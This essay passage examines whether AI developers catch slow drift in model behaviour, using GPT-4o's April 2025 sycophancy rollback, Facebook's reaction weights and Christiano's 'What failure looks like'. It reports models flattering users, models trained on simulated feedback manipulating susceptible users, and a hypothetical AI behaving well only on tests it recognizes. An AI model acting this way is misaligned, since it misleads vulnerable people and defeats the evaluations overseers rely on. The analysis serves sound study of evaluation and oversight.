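The optimist only has to claim that companies will usually catch drift before it does much damage, not that they will catch every fault within a week. Many products become safer this way, because engineers learn from small failures what to fix before a large one happens.

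### How long did the fault last?

The first premise is true of the April 25 update. But if the failure was GPT-4o's general tendency to validate people too much, OpenAI removed only the worst version within five days and kept a milder one as the default for about 25 times as long.

The optimist can fairly defend restoring the March version in an emergency, since a company should deal with the worst fault first. But that version's faults are more like slow drift than the April update's are, and nobody corrected them quickly.

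OpenAI was also lucky that the fault was so obvious. It wrote that it had expected "a fairly subtle update", which was one reason it didn't do more to announce the changes. If the update had been that subtle, users would have had much less to complain about. Since OpenAI misjudged the size of this change so badly, it can't rely on its next mistake being as easy to notice.

At both OpenAI and Facebook, someone inside the company was uneasy before launch. The main difference is that OpenAI then faced a public outcry that began within a day or two of a specific release, whereas Facebook's staff spent years collecting evidence and debating the weights. This suggests that slow drift can persist even when some employees suspect it, because no single event forces the company to decide.

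Public pressure can influence a company even without a scandal. In July 2020, when Facebook's staff were deciding whether the "angry" reaction should count for 0 or 0.5 points, they asked the communications department which would be easier to defend to outsiders. OpenAI has also corrected faults without an outcry. It rolled back a version of o4-mini after its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, and it traced its models' use of goblins in metaphors to a reward signal. These cases support optimism about slower drift, but undeserved praise is harder to count than content flags or mentions of goblins.

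### Would later faults be as easy to expose?

People noticed the April update because it was sudden and crude. Slow drift may be subtler, and most people miss milder sycophancy, so the public is unlikely to provide the same warning again.

The optimist's best reply is that companies no longer have to wait for the public to notice problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests in April 2025 and sped up the work after the rollback. OpenAI used a sycophancy score for GPT-5 and now searches conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm. The tools that followed this crude failure may therefore catch subtler ones.

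This is a good reason for optimism, but the evidence is now the quality of the tests since April rather than the speed of the April correction, which depended on users. A test can detect April's kind of flattery well and still be poor at detecting other kinds. In the simulated-feedback experiment, standard sycophancy tests showed little or no change in models that had learned to encourage gambling and drug use. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its evaluations would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use, particularly for "more subtle or emerging issues".

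Anthropic's data include a possible example of slower drift. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions seemed to rise over the year, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around that time, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the new models caused the rise. The mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

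Anthropic could narrow down the causes by giving the same set of 2024 conversations to each version of Claude and grading the replies. If later versions did worse on the same conversations, the models would be at least part of the cause.

### What an alarm for slow drift would need

Suppose a model gives unwarranted agreement in 10% of the cases where it could, and each release adds one percentage point. An alarm sounds when a release is at least three points worse than the version the company compares it with.

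| Release | Unwarranted agreement | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | | |
| 1 | 11% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 12% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | 13% | 1 point | 3 points, alarm sounds |
| 10 | 20% | 1 point | 10 points |

The alarm never sounds if the company compares each release only with the one before, even though unwarranted agreement doubles in ten releases. Comparing each release with the original version would set off the alarm at the third release, though random measurement error might make it sound a release earlier or later.

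As in the earlier example of weak café plans, the accumulated rise is also much easier to detect than a single step. By the same statistical standards, a tester needs about 14,700 replies from each version to distinguish 11% from 10%, about 1,800 to distinguish 13% from 10%, and about 200 to distinguish 20% from 10%. A small test is enough to detect the accumulated rise, provided the company has kept the original model or its replies.

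The choice of original version also matters. If OpenAI had used the March version of GPT-4o, a later model could have passed while flattering people just as much. A fixed comparison shows only whether a model has become worse than the original, so the company also needs to decide how much unwarranted agreement it will accept.

Slow drift leaves more time to respond, which is a reason for optimism, but how much this helps depends on how soon the company notices. Suppose a crude update raises the rate of unwarranted agreement from 10% to 60% for five days. The excess is 50 percentage points for 5 days, or 250 point-days. If monthly releases each add one point instead, the total reaches 250 point-days after about 108 days, when the rate is still only 14%. If the fixed-baseline alarm goes off at the third release and the company takes another month to fix the model, the total is 180 point-days,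 less than for the crude update. If nobody notices for a year, the total is 2,340 point-days.

This calculation treats every unwarranted reply as equally harmful, which probably overstates the relative harm of slow drift, since the crudest replies may do more damage. But it shows why the extra time helps only if the company measures the right behavior. Facebook had years to notice what its reaction weights were promoting, and for most of that time its users saw more misinformation.

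Averages are also a poor guide to rare harm. OpenAI reported that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 would include only about seven such people. Suppose an update raises the share of harmful replies to them from 10% to 30%. A tester would need about 60 of their conversations with each version to detect the change reliably. To find 60 such people among ordinary users, the company would have to give each version to about 86,000 people and then work out which conversations to examine.

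The share of people at risk may be higher than 0.07%. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation, and some studies put them at 5% to 15% of the population. At that rate, 10,000 testers would include 500 to 1,500 of them. But most would be well during a short test, and a delusion that takes weeks to develop might appear only after the test ended.

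A company can avoid needing enormous samples by writing 60 conversations for the group it is worried about, or by having another model play such users. This takes little effort and is probably the best answer to rare harm, but it works only if the company knows which people to imitate. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that their model would stop targeting susceptible users if those users' share fell below 2%.

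### Can a company always go back?

OpenAI restored the March version in about a day, so the third premise was true in a narrow sense. A developer can keep old models indefinitely, which gives it an advantage over a carmaker that has to recall every faulty car. But OpenAI was unwilling to give up even the March version's improvements, and after a long drift the last version without the fault may be so old that almost nobody wants it.

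Instead of restoring an old model, the company can train a new one that keeps the improvements and loses the fault, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-5. Facebook also expected a trade-off when it cut the weight on "angry" reactions, but found no loss of activity. Companies may therefore overestimate how much they would lose by correcting a fault. OpenAI could have checked this in May 2025 by retraining the March version with less weight on user ratings and seeing whether it still wrote good code.

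Changing one weight may not be enough. In the earlier café example, if Facebook gives the angry faces no points, the false rumor still earns 170 points because of its long comments, while the owner's photo earns 100. Facebook had a similar problem when it tried to push down bad posts. It could halve a post's score, but some posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed near the top of the feed. Halving the rumor's original 270 points would leave it with 135, still more than the photo's 100.

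Other reward signals used to train a chatbot may have the same fault as thumbs-up clicks. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort a person's beliefs or decisions. A developer that stopped using thumbs-up clicks and relied on such a model might reduce the problem without removing it.

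People also adapt to a fault while it lasts. By April 2019, European political parties had told Facebook that the new ranking pushed them towards negative campaigning. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half to 80% negative. When Facebook changed the weights, it could stop rewarding such posts, but it could not undo the campaigns or make the parties go back to their old habits. If the café owner has signed a five-year lease because ChatGPT praised her plan, a franker model can't cancel the lease, though it can help with her next decision.

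Users who have adapted to a fault may not want it corrected. The protests over GPT-4o delayed its removal from ChatGPT by about six months but didn't prevent it. The longer a fault lasts, the more people will have built their work or relationships around it.

### Christiano's story of slow failure

The April episode can look like a small version of a failure that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described six years earlier. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that an AI catastrophe probably won't begin with a powerful machine suddenly taking over. In the first part of the scenario it describes, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, while other goals fall behind.

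In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of message and keep those that work. But trial and error is no use for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because nobody can easily measure whether he decided well. He draws similar contrasts between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

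As AI becomes more powerful, improving the measures does less to achieve the real goals. Companies earn profits by manipulating customers, and police make people feel safe by hiding failures. For a while, people notice such problems and respond with better measures or new restrictions. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to repair without AI, and the AI they use for the repairs is itself optimizing for something easy to measure. Many people really are getting richer, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano writes that there may be no "discrete point" at which everyone recognizes the failure.

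The events of April 2025 resemble the first part of this story in some ways. OpenAI could easily count thumbs-up clicks, but not how often ChatGPT helped someone make a good decision. When it trained on the clicks, the model became worse at something the company cared about. OpenAI then added new tests, a kind of repair Christiano expects to work for a while. The quick correction therefore fits his story about as well as it fits the optimist's.

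The fast correction should barely change anyone's confidence that companies will catch slow drift, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will generally catch it. They would expect a fault as crude as April's to be fixed quickly with 95% probability if companies are good at catching drift, and 90% if they aren't. After seeing the quick correction, they should be about 51% confident that companies will catch slow drift. They would have much stronger evidence if a company found and reversed a gradual rise in undeserved praise before the public complained. Suppose they expected that with 60% probability if companies are good at catching drift, and 10% if they aren't. Their confidence should then rise to about 86%.

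Christiano also warns that society may not respond until it gets a clear warning, and that if people fix small failures well, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all." OpenAI was still right to fix the April update quickly, because it would be wrong to leave people with a harmful model to raise awareness. But a company can fix a small failure and still treat it as a warning, for example by checking whether the same cause has affected its other models.

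Some people doubt the slow story. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the scenario in the first part of Christiano's essay is likely enough to worry about, though the critic considers none of their three objections decisive. In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk, argued that a long period of slow failure would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better AI and reverse most of these harms, including the manipulation that results when Facebook maximizes clicks. If they had lost the power to reverse them, the outcome would be far worse than slow decline.

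OpenAI already does some of this on a small scale by using language models to grade other models for sycophancy. Christiano is also less gloomy in his replies to comments on *What failure looks like* than in the essay itself. He thought people would most likely solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe, and that the slow period he described might be brief. He and Shulman disagree mainly about what happens if people don't solve enough of it.

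More basically, April 2025 is a weak comparison because Christiano describes a world that has become too complex for people to understand and repair. In April, OpenAI's staff chose the reward signals and their weights, and managers released the model despite testers' doubts. They made mistakes, but they could still withdraw the model and change how they trained the next one.

The second part of Christiano's essay fits the GPT-4o case even less well. He worries that training could produce AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would do well in training because that would bring it more influence, and it would behave well on any test it could recognize. Nothing indicates that GPT-4o was doing this. It produced more flattering replies because training had rewarded them, and there is no sign that it resisted when OpenAI changed its prompt and then replaced it.

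The resistance to removing GPT-4o in August 2025 came from people, and a popular model can be hard to withdraw even if it doesn't want anything. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano predicted that humans would eventually be unable to roll back some changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world wouldn't want them to, and that by then most of those "people" would be AI systems. GPT-4o's defenders were human customers, and OpenAI could listen to them, help them switch to another model or decide to disappoint them.

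The simulated-feedback experiment comes a little closer to what Christiano feared. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models write private reasoning before answering, the models were often willing to manipulate users, supposedly for the users' own good. In rare cases, the reasoning was openly harmful. But this reasoning may not have reflected what determined the replies, and the training rewarded good ratings within a conversation, not lasting influence. Training over as many as ten steps of a conversation was unstable and didn't make the models significantly more harmful than training over one or two steps, though Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-term training methods improve.
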